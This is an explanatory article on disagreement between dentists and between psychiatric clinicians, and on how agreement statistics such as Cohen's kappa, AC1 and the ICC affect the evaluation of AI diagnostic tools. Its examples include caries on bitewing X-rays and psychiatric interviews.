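# Disagreement between clinicians in dental and psychiatric diagnosis as a yardstick for AI diagnostic systems

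## Why two clinicians can reach different diagnoses

Diagnosis in dentistry and psychiatry depends heavily on how a clinician interprets the evidence, and another clinician may interpret it differently. A dentist looks for tooth decay (caries) on a bitewing, an X-ray taken inside the mouth that shows the crowns of the upper and lower back teeth. A psychiatrist or clinical psychologist talks with a patient and decides which mental disorder, if any, fits what the patient describes. Software now does versions of both jobs, and researchers usually score it against clinicians' opinions. How often clinicians disagree, and why, is therefore important in judging whether the software works.

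Arroyo-Bote, Herrero-Tarilonte and colleagues (2022), in *Dentist´s attitude and criteria in the diagnosis and treatment of caries lesions*, sent dentists in the Balearic Islands a photograph and an X-ray of the same patient's lower right back teeth, and 134 replied. The photograph showed two molars with stained grooves and no visible hole. Of these dentists, 55.5% said this was decay, 30.2% said it was not, and the rest did not know. They agreed more about the X-ray. Everyone who located decay on it marked the front surface of the first molar, and 86% marked the front surface of the second.

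Clinicians who watch the same psychiatric interview can disagree about the patient's symptoms too. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, Lenz, Naamanka and colleagues (2026) showed German clinicians videos of interviews in which an actor played the patient. The clinicians marked each of 100 possible symptoms as present, absent or impossible to assess. Any two who had watched the same interview gave the same mark about 65% of the time. Clinicians can also reach different diagnoses from the same written case. In *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) asked 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to diagnose written cases. For one case, 41% chose obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and 37% chose schizophrenia.

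Inexperience doesn't explain the disagreement. Boberg's team found that agreement didn't differ significantly between psychiatrists and residents, or between newcomers and doctors with fifteen or more years of practice.

### What each of them has to decide

A dentist uses a bitewing X-ray to decide whether a tooth surface has decay, how deep it goes and whether it needs a filling. Decay shows up as a dark patch because a tooth that has lost mineral lets more X-rays through. It starts in the enamel, the hard outer shell, can spread into the dentin underneath, and may eventually reach the pulp, where the nerve is. Depth matters because early decay can stop or even reverse. Fluoride and better cleaning can help the tooth regain mineral, whereas drilling permanently removes part of it.

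A psychiatric clinician decides which symptoms the patient has, how severe they are and how long they have lasted, and then which diagnosis fits. The rules come from the DSM, the American Psychiatric Association's manual, or the ICD, the World Health Organization's equivalent, which Boberg's doctors used. *The Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis Revisited* (Aboraya, Rankin and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of a major depressive episode, which requires two weeks of low mood or loss of pleasure, plus four more symptoms from a list that includes insomnia, fatigue, guilt and poor concentration. The clinician also has to judge whether another disorder better explains the symptoms.

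### Where the disagreement comes from

In *Reliability of DSM-IV Anxiety and Mood Disorders*, Brown, Di Nardo and colleagues (2001) examined why clinicians reached different diagnoses. They had 362 patients go through the same interview twice with different interviewers, usually within two weeks. The staff then met to compare diagnoses, and one of the researchers recorded the main reason for each mismatch. Most of their categories of reasons also apply to dentistry.

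Clinicians sometimes reach different diagnoses because the patient's condition or answers have changed. Brown's team distinguished between real change, where symptoms got better or worse between interviews, and cases where the patient gave the second interviewer different answers. In *Psychometric Properties of the Diagnostic Interview for Sexual Dysfunctions in Women*, changed answers explained 73.2% of the disagreements under DSM-5, the 2013 edition of the manual. In dentistry, an X-ray stays the same for every dentist who reads it, but the tooth itself constantly loses and regains mineral from its enamel, so two dentists who examine it a year apart could disagree and both be right.

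Measured agreement between clinicians depends partly on whether they assess the same interview. If two clinicians rate the same recording, their agreement, called inter-rater reliability, isn't affected by changes in the patient from one interview to the next. If each interviews the patient separately, those changes can also cause disagreement, so the resulting measure, test-retest reliability, tends to be lower. The DSM-5 field trials used separate interviews to include this variation, as Psychiatric News explained.

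Two clinicians may also be working from different facts. In an unscripted interview, each asks their own questions, and Aboraya's team point out that clinicians tend to pursue whatever is most pressing that day. The same patient might be diagnosed with depression when they come in low and with post-traumatic stress disorder after a week of nightmares and flashbacks, without anyone checking whether they have both. The problem is plainer in dentistry. In the Balearic survey, 68.2% of dentists did not suspect decay between the teeth when they had only the photograph, but 99.2% saw it once they had the X-ray.

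Two clinicians can see different things in identical material. Early decay between teeth often appears on a bitewing X-ray as a faint, ambiguous shadow that readers overlook, according to *Human-AI Collaboration in Proximal Early Caries Lesion Detection*. Healthy teeth also have low-contrast areas near the neck, and Arroyo-Bote and colleagues blame these for the 9% of respondents who marked decay on the back surface of the second molar. Dentists also don't reliably agree with their own earlier readings. In *Intraoral vs. extraoral bitewing radiography for approximal caries detection*, Quintus and Schulze (2025) had 24 dentists reread the same X-rays after at least a month. On ordinary bitewings, the two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.48 on average (1 would be perfect).

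In psychiatry, noticing symptoms is hard to separate from judging how much each one matters. The doctors in the study by Boberg and colleagues all read the same text. The researchers suspect that many focused on conspicuous symptoms such as obsessions and gave too little weight to psychotic symptoms, which should have taken precedence under the ICD's rules.

Clinicians can also agree on a patient's symptoms but disagree about whether they are enough for a diagnosis. Brown's interviewers rated the severity of each disorder from 0 to 8, and 4 was the lowest score that counted as a diagnosis. Two interviewers could hear the same account, rate it 3 and 4, and so disagree on the diagnosis despite nearly agreeing on severity. Brown and colleagues report that for many disorders, a common source of disagreement was whether symptoms were numerous, severe or long-lasting enough.

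Dentists similarly differ in how deep decay must be before they fill it. In *Knowledge and Opinions of French Dental Students*, 10.7% of respondents would fill a lesion on the biting surface while it was still in the enamel, 72.3% would wait until it reached the outer third of the dentin, and 16.9% would wait longer still. Half the respondents in *Restorative treatment decisions for carious lesions*, a survey of Russian dentists and students, would fill decay between the teeth at the enamel stage. *Clinical practice guideline adaptation for risk-based caries management*, produced by an Iranian panel, reports that existing guidelines also differ on when to leave decay between the teeth unfilled. These are disagreements about treatment, since two dentists can agree on the depth of a lesion and still disagree about whether to fill it.

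Sometimes the diagnostic category itself causes the disagreement. Lilienfeld, Smith and Watts (2016), in *Diagnosis and Classification*, describe psychiatric diagnoses as open concepts with fuzzy boundaries. For example, under DSM-IV, the edition Brown's team used, a clinician should not diagnose generalized anxiety disorder if the anxiety occurs only during a mood disorder, so the diagnosis can depend on whether a patient remembers worrying in the months when they weren't depressed. Clinicians also don't always follow the criteria. More than half of those surveyed in *Attitudes of mental health clinicians toward perceived inaccuracy of a schizophrenia diagnosis* reported having diagnosed schizophrenia in a patient who did not meet them.

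Dental diagnosis also depends on where clinicians draw the line, though less than psychiatric diagnosis does. Decay is a gradual loss of mineral, so someone has to decide when a stained groove counts as a lesion. Sixteen specialists spent two days trying to define the field's vocabulary, and they reached consensus on 17 of the 55 terms they discussed.

How much each source contributes to disagreement depends on the study. In 1962 Ward and colleagues had one psychiatrist interview a patient and a second do the same after the patient had rested for a few minutes. The two psychiatrists then worked out why their diagnoses differed. According to Aboraya and colleagues, the psychiatrists attributed 62.5% of the disagreement to inadequate categories, 32.5% to the clinicians and 5% to the patient. These shares are a poor guide to a modern clinic, because the study predates the explicit criteria that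 DSM-III introduced in 1980 and the short break gave patients little time to change.

Some disagreement will also remain however well clinicians are trained. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023), a study of AI for diagnosing skin conditions from photographs, distinguishes mistakes by the experts who label the cases from ambiguity in the cases themselves. More experts, or better-trained ones, can reduce the mistakes but generally can't resolve the ambiguity, because a single image may not contain the answer. Unfortunately, both lead experts to disagree, so the disagreement alone doesn't show which is the cause.

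### Two clinicians can agree and both be wrong

Reliability is whether repeated assessments give the same result, and validity is whether that result is right. In an example adapted from Aboraya's team, a scale that always reads ten pounds too heavy is perfectly reliable but not valid.

To check whether diagnoses are right, researchers need an answer key, called a reference standard. They compare a clinician's or machine's diagnoses with it to measure sensitivity, the share of diseased cases called diseased, and specificity, the share of healthy cases called healthy.

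Suppose a microscope reveals decay on 20 of 100 tooth surfaces. Two dentists, who have only the X-rays, both find the same 10 decayed surfaces, miss the other 10, and correctly identify all 80 healthy ones. They agree on every surface, and each has a specificity of 100% (80/80) and a sensitivity of 50% (10/20). If the first dentist's reading replaces the microscope as the reference standard, the second dentist's measured sensitivity rises to 100%, even though both dentists still miss 10 decayed surfaces.

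Quintus and Schulze set 80 extracted teeth in artificial jaws, X-rayed them and had 27 dentists look for decay, then compared the readings with thin sections of the teeth under a microscope. On ordinary bitewings, the dentists' average sensitivity at the first reading was 31% and their average specificity was 87%. Two dentists who each find 31% of the decayed surfaces find at most 62% between them, so they wrongly agree that at least 38% are sound. The test was hard because most of the lesions had not got past the enamel, and the dentists were better at telling deeper decay from sound tooth.

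The case that split Boberg's doctors looks similar. The researchers' reference diagnosis was schizophrenia. Two doctors picked at random would both say OCD about 17% of the time (0.41 × 0.41) and both say schizophrenia about 14% of the time, so they were slightly more likely to agree on OCD than on the reference diagnosis. The reference diagnosis could itself be wrong. It came from a consensus of psychiatric experts, and Boberg's team present it as a best estimate.

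### What could settle the argument

The big difference between dentistry and psychiatry is that a tooth has a physical state that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the X-ray, and a researcher can check it by sawing the tooth open and examining it under a microscope. Someone still has to decide what counts as decay. Quintus and Schulze counted whitish, opaque or dark discoloration, and one of the two did the grading. But this takes much less judgment than inferring decay from a shadow on an X-ray.

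Researchers cannot section a living patient's teeth to confirm a diagnosis, so they use other reference standards. *In Vivo Comparison of Laser Fluorescence, Near-Infrared Transillumination, and Conventional Methods* checked suspected dentin decay by opening the tooth. For enamel decay, it used a diagnosis agreed on by three examiners, because drilling just to check would have been unethical. Other studies rely on weaker reference standards. *Diagnostic Accuracy Study of Near-Infrared Transillumination for Interproximal Dentinal Caries Detection* used the bitewing radiograph, which it acknowledges is not a true gold standard. Dental diagnoses can therefore be verified independently in principle, but in living patients they often are not.

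Most psychiatric diagnoses, including schizophrenia and depression, can't be confirmed by a tissue sample, blood test or scan. Psychiatrists rely instead on indirect evidence, which Robins and Guze organized into five kinds in 1970: clinical description, laboratory study, exclusion of other disorders, follow-up and family study. *The Validity of Psychiatric Diagnosis Revisited* (Aboraya, France and colleagues, 2005) reviews what researchers have since learned from this evidence. Over years and many patients, it can show whether a diagnostic category is valid, but it is much less useful for deciding which of two clinicians is right about a particular patient.

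Some psychiatrists think critics make too much of this. Ronald Pies argues that agreement on several major psychiatric disorders is about as good as agreement in other medical specialties. He may well be right about reliability, but doctors in other specialties more often have a test they can use when they disagree.

### Who writes the answer key

Current dental AI systems analyze images. Diagnocat, a commercial system, highlights suspected decay on a bitewing X-ray, labels it as enamel or dentin, and attaches a probability. Giannakopoulos, Kavadella and colleagues (2026) tested it on 1,540 tooth surfaces in *Evaluating AI diagnostic accuracy in approximal dental caries detection on bitewing radiographs*. Two experienced academics created the answer key. They read the X-rays separately, differed on 62 surfaces, and reviewed those together until they agreed. Diagnocat marked 141 of the 193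 surfaces they judged decayed, a sensitivity of 73%, and 77 surfaces they judged healthy.

Most of those 77 are probably mistakes, but Diagnocat may have been right about some of them. The answer key came from two people looking at X-rays. Nobody opened the teeth to check, and microscope examination has shown how much decay dentists can miss on an X-ray.

Psychiatric AI tools analyze words with language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone app in which three small models, further trained on conversations between psychiatrists and patients, produce assessments in line with DSM-5 for a clinician to consider. Lenz and colleagues had ten models read transcripts of their acted interviews and fill in the same 100-symptom form as the clinicians, who had seen the full video. The best models matched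 an answer key written by three experts on 72% of the items, and the clinicians matched it on 68% on average.

The models' answers were slightly closer than the clinicians' to those of the three experts who wrote the answer key. Because clinicians differ, another three experts might have written a different key, so this result does not by itself show that AI is more accurate than clinicians.

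## Measuring agreement between raters

The more often experts disagree, the more an answer key would change if another panel of experts wrote it. Percent agreement, the simplest measure, is the share of cases on which two raters give the same answer. In the bitewing study by Giannakopoulos and colleagues, the two experts' first readings matched on 1,478 of the 1,540 tooth surfaces, or 96%.

Most of the surfaces were healthy, so two readers could agree on most of them without being good at finding decay. A dentist who called every surface healthy without looking at the X-rays would agree with the first expert on 1,348 surfaces, or 87.5%, and would match the final answer key about as often. Diagnocat's reported accuracy of 91.6% looks less impressive compared with that.

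### Cohen's kappa

Kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance. It needs only four counts, which for the two experts were:

| | Expert 2: decayed | Expert 2: healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1: decayed | 154 | 38 | 192 |
| Expert 1: healthy | 24 | 1,324 | 1,348 |
| Total | 178 | 1,362 | 1,540 |

The observed agreement, Po, is (154 + 1,324) / 1,540, or 0.960. To get the chance agreement, Pe, suppose that each expert marked the same number of surfaces as before but picked them at random. They would both mark about 22 surfaces (192 × 178 / 1,540) and both pass over about 1,192 (1,348 × 1,362 / 1,540). That makes 1,214 agreements out of 1,540, so Pe is 0.789. Kappa is then

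κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe) = (0.960 − 0.789) / (1 − 0.789) = 0.81.

The experts agreed on 264 more surfaces than chance would produce, and the maximum possible was 326 more. The dentist who never looks gets a kappa of 0 because chance would produce all of that agreement.

Measuring agreement separately for decayed and healthy surfaces also helps. Positive agreement is twice the number of surfaces that both experts marked as decayed, divided by the total number of marks they made, which gives 2 × 154 / (192 + 178) = 0.83. The same calculation for healthy surfaces gives a negative agreement of 0.98. So when one expert marked a surface as decayed, the other did too about 83% of the time, and when one called it healthy, the other marked it as decayed about 2% of the time. The difference between these rates is 0.81, the same as kappa.

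Strictly speaking, that gap equals Scott's pi, also called the intraclass kappa, which is closely related to Cohen's kappa. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Cohen's kappa calculates chance agreement from each rater's own rate of positive answers, while Scott's pi averages the two rates into p and uses p² + (1 − p)². Averaging makes sense when the raters are interchangeable, like two clinicians who happened to be on duty, and the DSM-5 field trials used the intraclass kappa. For the bitewing experts, both statistics are 0.81 because the two experts marked decay at nearly the same rate.

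Cohen's kappa and Scott's pi give different values when one rater says yes much more often than the other. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* (Shankar and Bangdiwala, 2014) includes two invented pairs of raters who each agree on 60 of 100 cases. In one pair, both raters say yes 60 times, and kappa is 0.17. In the other, one rater says yes 75 times and the other 45 times, and kappa is 0.24. Scott's pi is 0.17 for both pairs. Kappa is higher for the pair whose rates of saying yes differ more, and *A formal proof of a paradox associated with Cohen's kappa* (2010) shows that this is a general property of kappa's formula.

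### Why the software's kappa is not comparable with the experts'

The experts' kappa of 0.81 measures reliability, because it compares two people's independent first readings. Diagnocat's kappa of 0.64 compares the software with the consensus those experts later reached through discussion, so the lower figure does not show that the software is less reliable than a dentist. It is meant to show validity, but it is weak evidence because the consensus is itself an opinion.

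Scoring the experts against their own consensus would overstate their accuracy. Suppose their discussion changed only the 62 surfaces they disagreed on. On each of those, one expert's first answer went into the answer key, so the experts would average 31 mismatches with the key, compared with 129 for Diagnocat. An expert with 31 mismatches would have a kappa of about 0.9, but only because that expert helped write the key.

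A fairer test would compare Diagnocat with each expert's first reading. The published counts don't include that comparison, but they are enough to calculate a minimum number of mismatches. On each of the 62 surfaces where the experts disagreed, Diagnocat must have matched one expert and contradicted the other, which adds an average of 31 mismatches per expert. Even if it got all 62 wrong according to the key, it contradicted both experts on at least 67 other surfaces. It therefore differed from each expert on at least 98 surfaces on average, while the experts differed from each other on 62.

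Diagnocat therefore agreed with these experts less than they agreed with each other. This doesn't show whether Diagnocat or the experts were more accurate, since nobody examined the teeth directly. The experts' agreement may also be unusually high, because they worked at the same university and held a session beforehand to align how they applied the grading criteria. Two dentists in separate practices would not normally do this.

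### What happens when disease becomes rarer

Kappa depends on how common the disease is, even if the raters' skill stays the same. Suppose two dentists each have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%, and make their mistakes independently. They agree on a surface when both are right (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01). So they agree on 82% of surfaces, however many are decayed.

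If half the surfaces are decayed, each dentist marks half of all surfaces. Chance agreement is then 50%, and kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.64. If only 10% are decayed, each dentist marks 18% of surfaces, and half of those marks are false alarms. Chance agreement rises to 0.18² + 0.82², or 70%. This leaves much less room to do better than chance, so kappa drops to 0.39.

| Surfaces decayed | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | Positive agreement |
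|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 50% | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 10% | 82% | 70% | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 82% | 81% | 0.07 | 0.17 |

The University of York's *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a set of teaching notes, derives the general formula. If a share p of cases has the disease and each rater is right with probability q, whether or not the patient has it, then

κ = p(1 − p) / [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²].

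For any q between 0.5 and 1, kappa is highest when half the cases have the disease and falls toward zero as the disease becomes very rare or nearly universal.

A kappa of 0.07 between two dentists reflects a real problem, even if each is right 90% of the time. If 10 of 1,000 tooth surfaces are decayed, each dentist correctly marks 9 of them but also marks 99 sound ones as decayed. Most of their marks are false alarms, and the two dentists' false alarms are mostly on different surfaces.

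Two real dentists' mistakes are probably not independent, since the same ambiguous shadow can mislead both. This correlation would raise their kappa without making either dentist more accurate.

According to the University of York notes, a study that deliberately includes extra patients with a rare condition will get a higher kappa than the same raters would get in the wider population. This matters for comparing AI studies, because a kappa from a sample where half the teeth are decayed can't fairly be compared with one from the bitewing study, where 12.5% of surfaces were decayed according to the answer key.

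### The kappa paradox

In 1990 Feinstein and Cicchetti described how raters can agree often but have a low kappa. Shankar and Bangdiwala give examples with 100 cases each. Two raters who agree on 85 cases have a kappa of 0.70 if they split the cases about evenly between yes and no, but 0.32 if they say yes to almost all of them. In the most extreme example, two raters agree on 90 cases and have a kappa of −0.05, which is worse than chance.

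This may not be a serious problem for kappa. In the extreme example, each rater picks out five cases as different from the rest, and they never pick the same one. If the raters were dentists who each found five decayed surfaces with no overlap, it would be strange to say that they agree well about decay, even though they give the same answer on 90% of surfaces.

Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting positive and negative agreement separately. In the example with a kappa of 0.32, positive agreement is 0.91 and negative agreement is 0.40, so the raters agree well on the common answer but poorly on the rare one. de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues (2013) also favor this approach in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ*, because clinicians learn more from the two figures than from kappa.

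Others have tried to replace kappa with a different single number. The prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) is 2Po − 1, so it contains the same information as percent agreement. Kilem Gwet's AC1 keeps kappa's form but changes the estimate of chance agreement to 2p(1 − p), where p is again the raters' average rate of positive answers. Gwet assumes that raters guess on some cases and are certain about the rest, and he takes lopsided ratings as a sign that they rarely guess. Shankar and Bangdiwala prefer a third measure, the B-statistic, which Bangdiwala devised. If both raters say yes on a cases and both say no on d cases, the B-statistic is (a² + d²) / (Y₁Y₂ + N₁N₂), where Y₁ and Y₂ are the two raters' totals for yes and N₁ and N₂ are their totals for no.

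The case for AC1 is that it stays close to percent agreement when one answer is much more common than the other, as *High Agreement and High Prevalence* found across a range of prevalences. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which Gwet co-wrote, makes a similar argument using diagnoses of personality disorders. Four pairs of raters agreed on schizoid personality disorder in 88% to 100% of cases. The lowest kappa was 0.565, while AC1 for the same ratings was 0.757, which the study describes as more in line with how often the raters agreed.

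Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet’s AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen’s kappa*, argue that this is a flaw in AC1. They point out that its formula for chance agreement, 2p(1 − p), is oddly the probability that two independent raters with the same rate of positive answers would disagree. If two raters each say yes to 90% of cases, they must agree on at least 80%. At that minimum, AC1 is still 0.76, while kappa is −0.11. For the two hypothetical dentists with 90% sensitivity and specificity, AC1 rises from 0.64 to 0.78 as decay falls from 50% of surfaces to 1%.

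The dentist who never looks at the X-rays is a good test of these alternatives. Compared with the first bitewing expert, this dentist scores 0.75 on PABAK, 0.86 on AC1 and 0.88 on the B-statistic, but 0 on kappa. A measure for judging diagnostic software shouldn't give a high score to a system that ignores the image, so Vach and Gerke seem to have the better argument. Still, kappa alone doesn't show whether raters disagree about the sick patients or the healthy ones. Publishing all four counts, as Giannakopoulos and colleagues did, lets readers calculate whichever measure they prefer.

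### Grades, scores and larger groups of raters

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. This makes it a poor fit for grading the depth of decay, where confusing enamel decay with dentin decay is a smaller mistake than confusing a healthy tooth with one decayed to the pulp. Weighted kappa penalizes each disagreement according to how far apart the grades are. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed total penalty to the total expected by chance. The penalties for ratings one, two or three grades apart are 1, 2 and 3 with linear weights, and 1, 4 and 9 with quadratic weights.

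The choice of weights makes a big difference to kappa. In an example from the York notes, a family doctor and a health visitor rated the same patients' physical health as poor, fair, good or excellent. Their kappa was 0.13 without weights, 0.23 with linear weights and 0.35 with quadratic weights. Cohen recommended that a committee of experts choose the weights, but the York notes suggest that most people probably use their software's default.

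Even a weighted kappa doesn't show whether disagreement is noise (unsystematic scatter) or bias (a consistent tendency in one direction). Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, analyzed how two neurologists classified 149 patients in Winnipeg, from certain multiple sclerosis down to doubtful or absent. The neurologists chose the same category for only 43% of patients, a kappa of about 0.21. Their totals show that much of this disagreement was bias, since the neurologist from Winnipeg called 84 cases certain and the one from New Orleans called 44 certain.

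Fleiss' kappa is the usual choice for more than two raters. For each case, it calculates the share of rater pairs that agree. If seven of ten dentists see decay and three don't, 24 of the 45 pairs agree, or 53%. It then averages this share over all the cases and corrects for chance, using how often the whole group chose each answer. It doesn't track who gave which answer, so different cases can have different raters.

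Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with categories, grades or numerical scores, even if some ratings are missing. That makes it useful for AI datasets in which each clinician has labeled only some of the images.

For scores, such as the 0-to-8 severity ratings that Brown's interviewers used, researchers generally report the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between patients. If patients account for 3 units of variance, and raters and random error together account for 1, the ICC is 3 / (3 + 1), or 0.75. Like kappa, the ICC depends on the sample, so the same interviewers will get a lower ICC if all their patients are about equally ill.

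The ICC also has versions that can give very different results. Suppose one interviewer scores three patients 2, 4 and 6, and another scores them 4, 6 and 8. The consistency version gives a perfect 1, because the gaps between patients are the same for both interviewers. The absolute-agreement version gives 0.67, because the second interviewer always scores 2 points higher. If a score of 4 is enough for a diagnosis, only the absolute-agreement version is suitable, because the interviewers disagree about whether the first patient has the disorder.

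### What counts as good agreement

Researchers often describe kappa values in words using a scale from Landis and Koch, who called its divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing the multiple sclerosis example. In their dental study, Giannakopoulos and colleagues use the scale to describe the experts' agreement as "almost perfect" and Diagnocat's as "substantial."

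The experts' kappa was 0.8096, which barely qualifies as "almost perfect" because it rounds up to 0.81, where that category begins. If they had disagreed on two more of the surfaces they both marked as decayed, kappa would have been 0.80, which counts as "substantial." The standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.76 to 0.86, but the true uncertainty is probably greater because the formula treats surfaces in the same mouth as unrelated.

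The labels also ignore prevalence. Agreement between the two hypothetical dentists with 90% sensitivity and specificity goes from "substantial" to "fair" to "slight" as decay becomes rarer, even though neither gets worse at reading X-rays. The labels shouldn't be applied to AC1 either, because its values aren't comparable with kappa's, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* also warns. For the same personality disorder ratings, agreement was "moderate" by kappa but "substantial" by AC1.

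Psychiatrists have argued about where to set the bar. Before the DSM-5 field trials reported their results, the researchers planning them proposed a more forgiving scale:

| Kappa | Landis and Koch | DSM-5 planners |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 to 0.4 | Fair | Acceptable |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | Moderate | A realistic goal |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | Substantial | Cause for celebration |
| Above 0.8 | Almost perfect | Almost miraculous |

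Spitzer, Williams and Endicott (2012), in *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, objected that psychiatric researchers had traditionally followed a standard set by the statistician Joseph Fleiss, under which any kappa below 0.4 is poor. A kappa of 0.35 is therefore "poor," "fair" or "acceptable" depending on the scale. The DSM-5 planners had justified their scale by citing similar values elsewhere in medicine, including 0.39 to 0.43 for skin infections in children. Spitzer and colleagues replied that the researchers who ran the skin study had themselves called that reliability poor.

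The planners defended values of 0.2 to 0.4 mainly for rare disorders, where a few random errors can outnumber the true cases. If clinicians diagnose a disorder in 5% of patients with an intraclass kappa of 0.2, someone who gets the diagnosis once has a 24% chance of getting it from a second clinician, compared with 4% for someone who didn't get it the first time. That sixfold difference might be good enough for deciding whom to assess further. It is much less reassuring for a patient about to start treatment, since a second clinician would reject the diagnosis about three times in four.

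## How far dentists disagree

Studies of agreement between dentists have reported kappas from near 0.2 to 1 (perfect agreement), partly because the dentists were judging different things. Some studies had them judge whether a tooth had a lesion, some how deep it went, and some whether to treat it. Only the first two judgments consist of reading the X-ray, which is what dental AI does.

### One patient, 50 dentists

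The best-known evidence is a 1997 Reader's Digest article, *I Went to 50 Different Dentists*. The reporter, William Ecenbarger, took a set of X-rays to 50 dentists across the United States, picked at random from the Yellow Pages. A panel of four dentists, including his own, agreed that he had one immediate problem, a lower molar that needed a crown or a filling. Fifteen of the 50 missed it. About a dozen recommended roughly the same treatment as the panel. One in Memphis wanted to crown all 28 of his teeth, and one in New York proposed 21 crowns and six veneers for $29,850.

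These quotes are weak evidence about diagnosis because they also reflect each dentist's taste in treatment and prices. The price of a single porcelain crown ranged from $329 to $1,150. Ecenbarger told every dentist that his employer would pay, which may have encouraged expensive plans, and some of the plans included cosmetic work. Pride (1997), in *Lets Review How Readers Digest Misrepresented Us*, complained that the article described only about half of the dentists. The complaint seems fair, although Pride sat on the board of an alliance for the type of dental plan that the article had criticized.

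Money is a less likely explanation for why 15 dentists missed the molar, since a generous employer gives a dentist no reason to overlook paid work. But this is only one tooth in one patient, and the panel could have been wrong about it.

### One set of X-rays, 136 dentists

The Dental AI Council's *Inconsistency in Radiographic Dental Diagnostics & Treatment Planning* (2020) avoided some of these problems. It gave 136 dentists the same full-mouth series of X-rays and lists of 11 diagnoses and 29 treatments, then applied a fixed price to each treatment. Sixty-six of the dentists practiced in the United States and 70 elsewhere, mostly in Peru and Spain.

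The published report lists no funder, but the council describes itself in *Our Mission* as "Organized by the AI company Pearl", which sells software that reads dental X-rays. Stanley (2021), Pearl's co-founder, wrote in *Dentistry has an inconsistency problem* that the company "helped facilitate" the survey. Tanz (2026), its chief executive, went further in *AI in Dentistry*, writing that "we asked 136 dentists". Pearl markets its software as a remedy for inconsistency, so it had an interest in the survey finding a lot of it.

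The dentists did not unanimously judge any tooth to be decayed, and no diagnosis drew more than 81% agreement. Both findings make the disagreement look greater than it was. Even if each of 136 dentists independently had a 98% chance of marking an obviously decayed tooth, all of them would mark it only about 6% of the time (0.98¹³⁶). The 81% was for noticing a non-metallic filling, and some of the other 19% may have noticed it but not ticked the box.

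Tanz's summary, that dentists agreed on any given pathology less than half the time, is also misleading, because the survey's figure for agreement is the share of dentists who ticked a diagnosis. If 10% tick decay on a tooth, that counts as 10% agreement, even though the other 90% agree that the tooth is sound. In that example, two dentists picked at random would give the same answer 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²).

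The dentists disagreed widely about some teeth. On the upper right first molar, 44% saw no decay, while 45% saw decay that had reached the dentin or come close to the pulp. Two dentists picked at random would agree on whether that tooth was decayed only about 51% of the time, compared with 50% if each had tossed a coin.

Dentists who saw decay often disagreed about its depth too:

| Tooth | Into enamel | Into dentin | Into pulp |
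|---|---|---|---|
| Upper right second premolar | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| Upper right first molar | 18% | 71% | 11% |
| Lower right second premolar | 44% | 56% | 1% |
| Lower left first molar | 17% | 38% | 45% |

These percentages are approximate because most dentists ticked only the deepest layer the decay had reached, while a few ticked every layer it had passed through. Disagreement about the lower left first molar matters most, since decay in the pulp can require a root canal and a crown instead of a filling.

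The dentists disagreed most clearly about how to treat an upper wisdom tooth. Eighty-nine marked it as impacted, meaning it had not come through properly. Of the 66 American dentists, 51 would extract it, compared with one of the 70 dentists elsewhere. At least 23 of those 89 practiced outside the United States (89 − 66), so most of that gap can't come from failing to see the problem. American dentists seem to have a different custom.

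Whole-mouth treatment plans ranged from a few hundred dollars to $36,000. The top figure was an outlier, but even after the council excluded the five plans above $18,000 and the dentists who proposed no treatment, the most expensive plan cost at least 20 times as much as the cheapest.

The survey can't show how often dentists disagree in practice, because it covers one mouth in poor condition and the dentists could not examine or question the patient. Adding clinical findings to the X-rays of 212 filled back teeth raised the number of recommended interventions from 7 to 16 in *Impact of using bitewing radiographs alone or in combination with clinical information*. Dentists may also take less care over a questionnaire than over a patient, as the council acknowledged. The survey had no answer key, so it can't show who was right either.

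### When dentists agree on the depth but not on the drill

Other surveys isolate the treatment decision by telling dentists how deep the decay is. *Restorative treatment decisions for carious lesions* used a common format, in which dentists read about a fictional 20-year-old with good hygiene and little active decay, looked at six drawings of a lesion getting deeper, and chose the earliest stage they thought needed immediate restorative treatment.

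*Dental Practitioners' Thresholds for Restorative Intervention in Carious Lesions* (Lundbeck, Pitchika and colleagues, 2025) reviews 47 publications from 22 countries. It estimates that 21% of practitioners would drill decay between the teeth while it was still confined to the enamel, and 42% would drill by the time it reached the boundary with the dentin. If 42% of dentists would drill and 58% would wait, two picked at random would disagree about whether to drill 49% of the time (2 × 0.42 × 0.58), even if they agreed on what the X-ray showed.

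Dentists' decisions to drill may depend on where they work. An estimated 3% of dentists in Scandinavia would drill enamel-only decay between teeth, compared with 40% in Latin America, although the plausible range for Latin America is 14% to 72%. Dentists may also have become less willing to drill biting surfaces. Before 2016, 78% would drill decay there that had reached the outer third of the dentin, compared with 40% in the three later datasets. Lundbeck and colleagues found no similar decline for decay between teeth.

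Some of this variation may come from the questionnaires. *When to intervene in the caries process*, an expert consensus reported by Banerjee, Splieth and colleagues, recommends basing the decision on whether the lesion is active, whether it has formed a cavity and whether the patient can keep it clean. A drawing of the lesion's depth leaves dentists to guess at some of this, and they may guess differently. The surveys also record what dentists say they would do, which may be more conservative than what they actually do.

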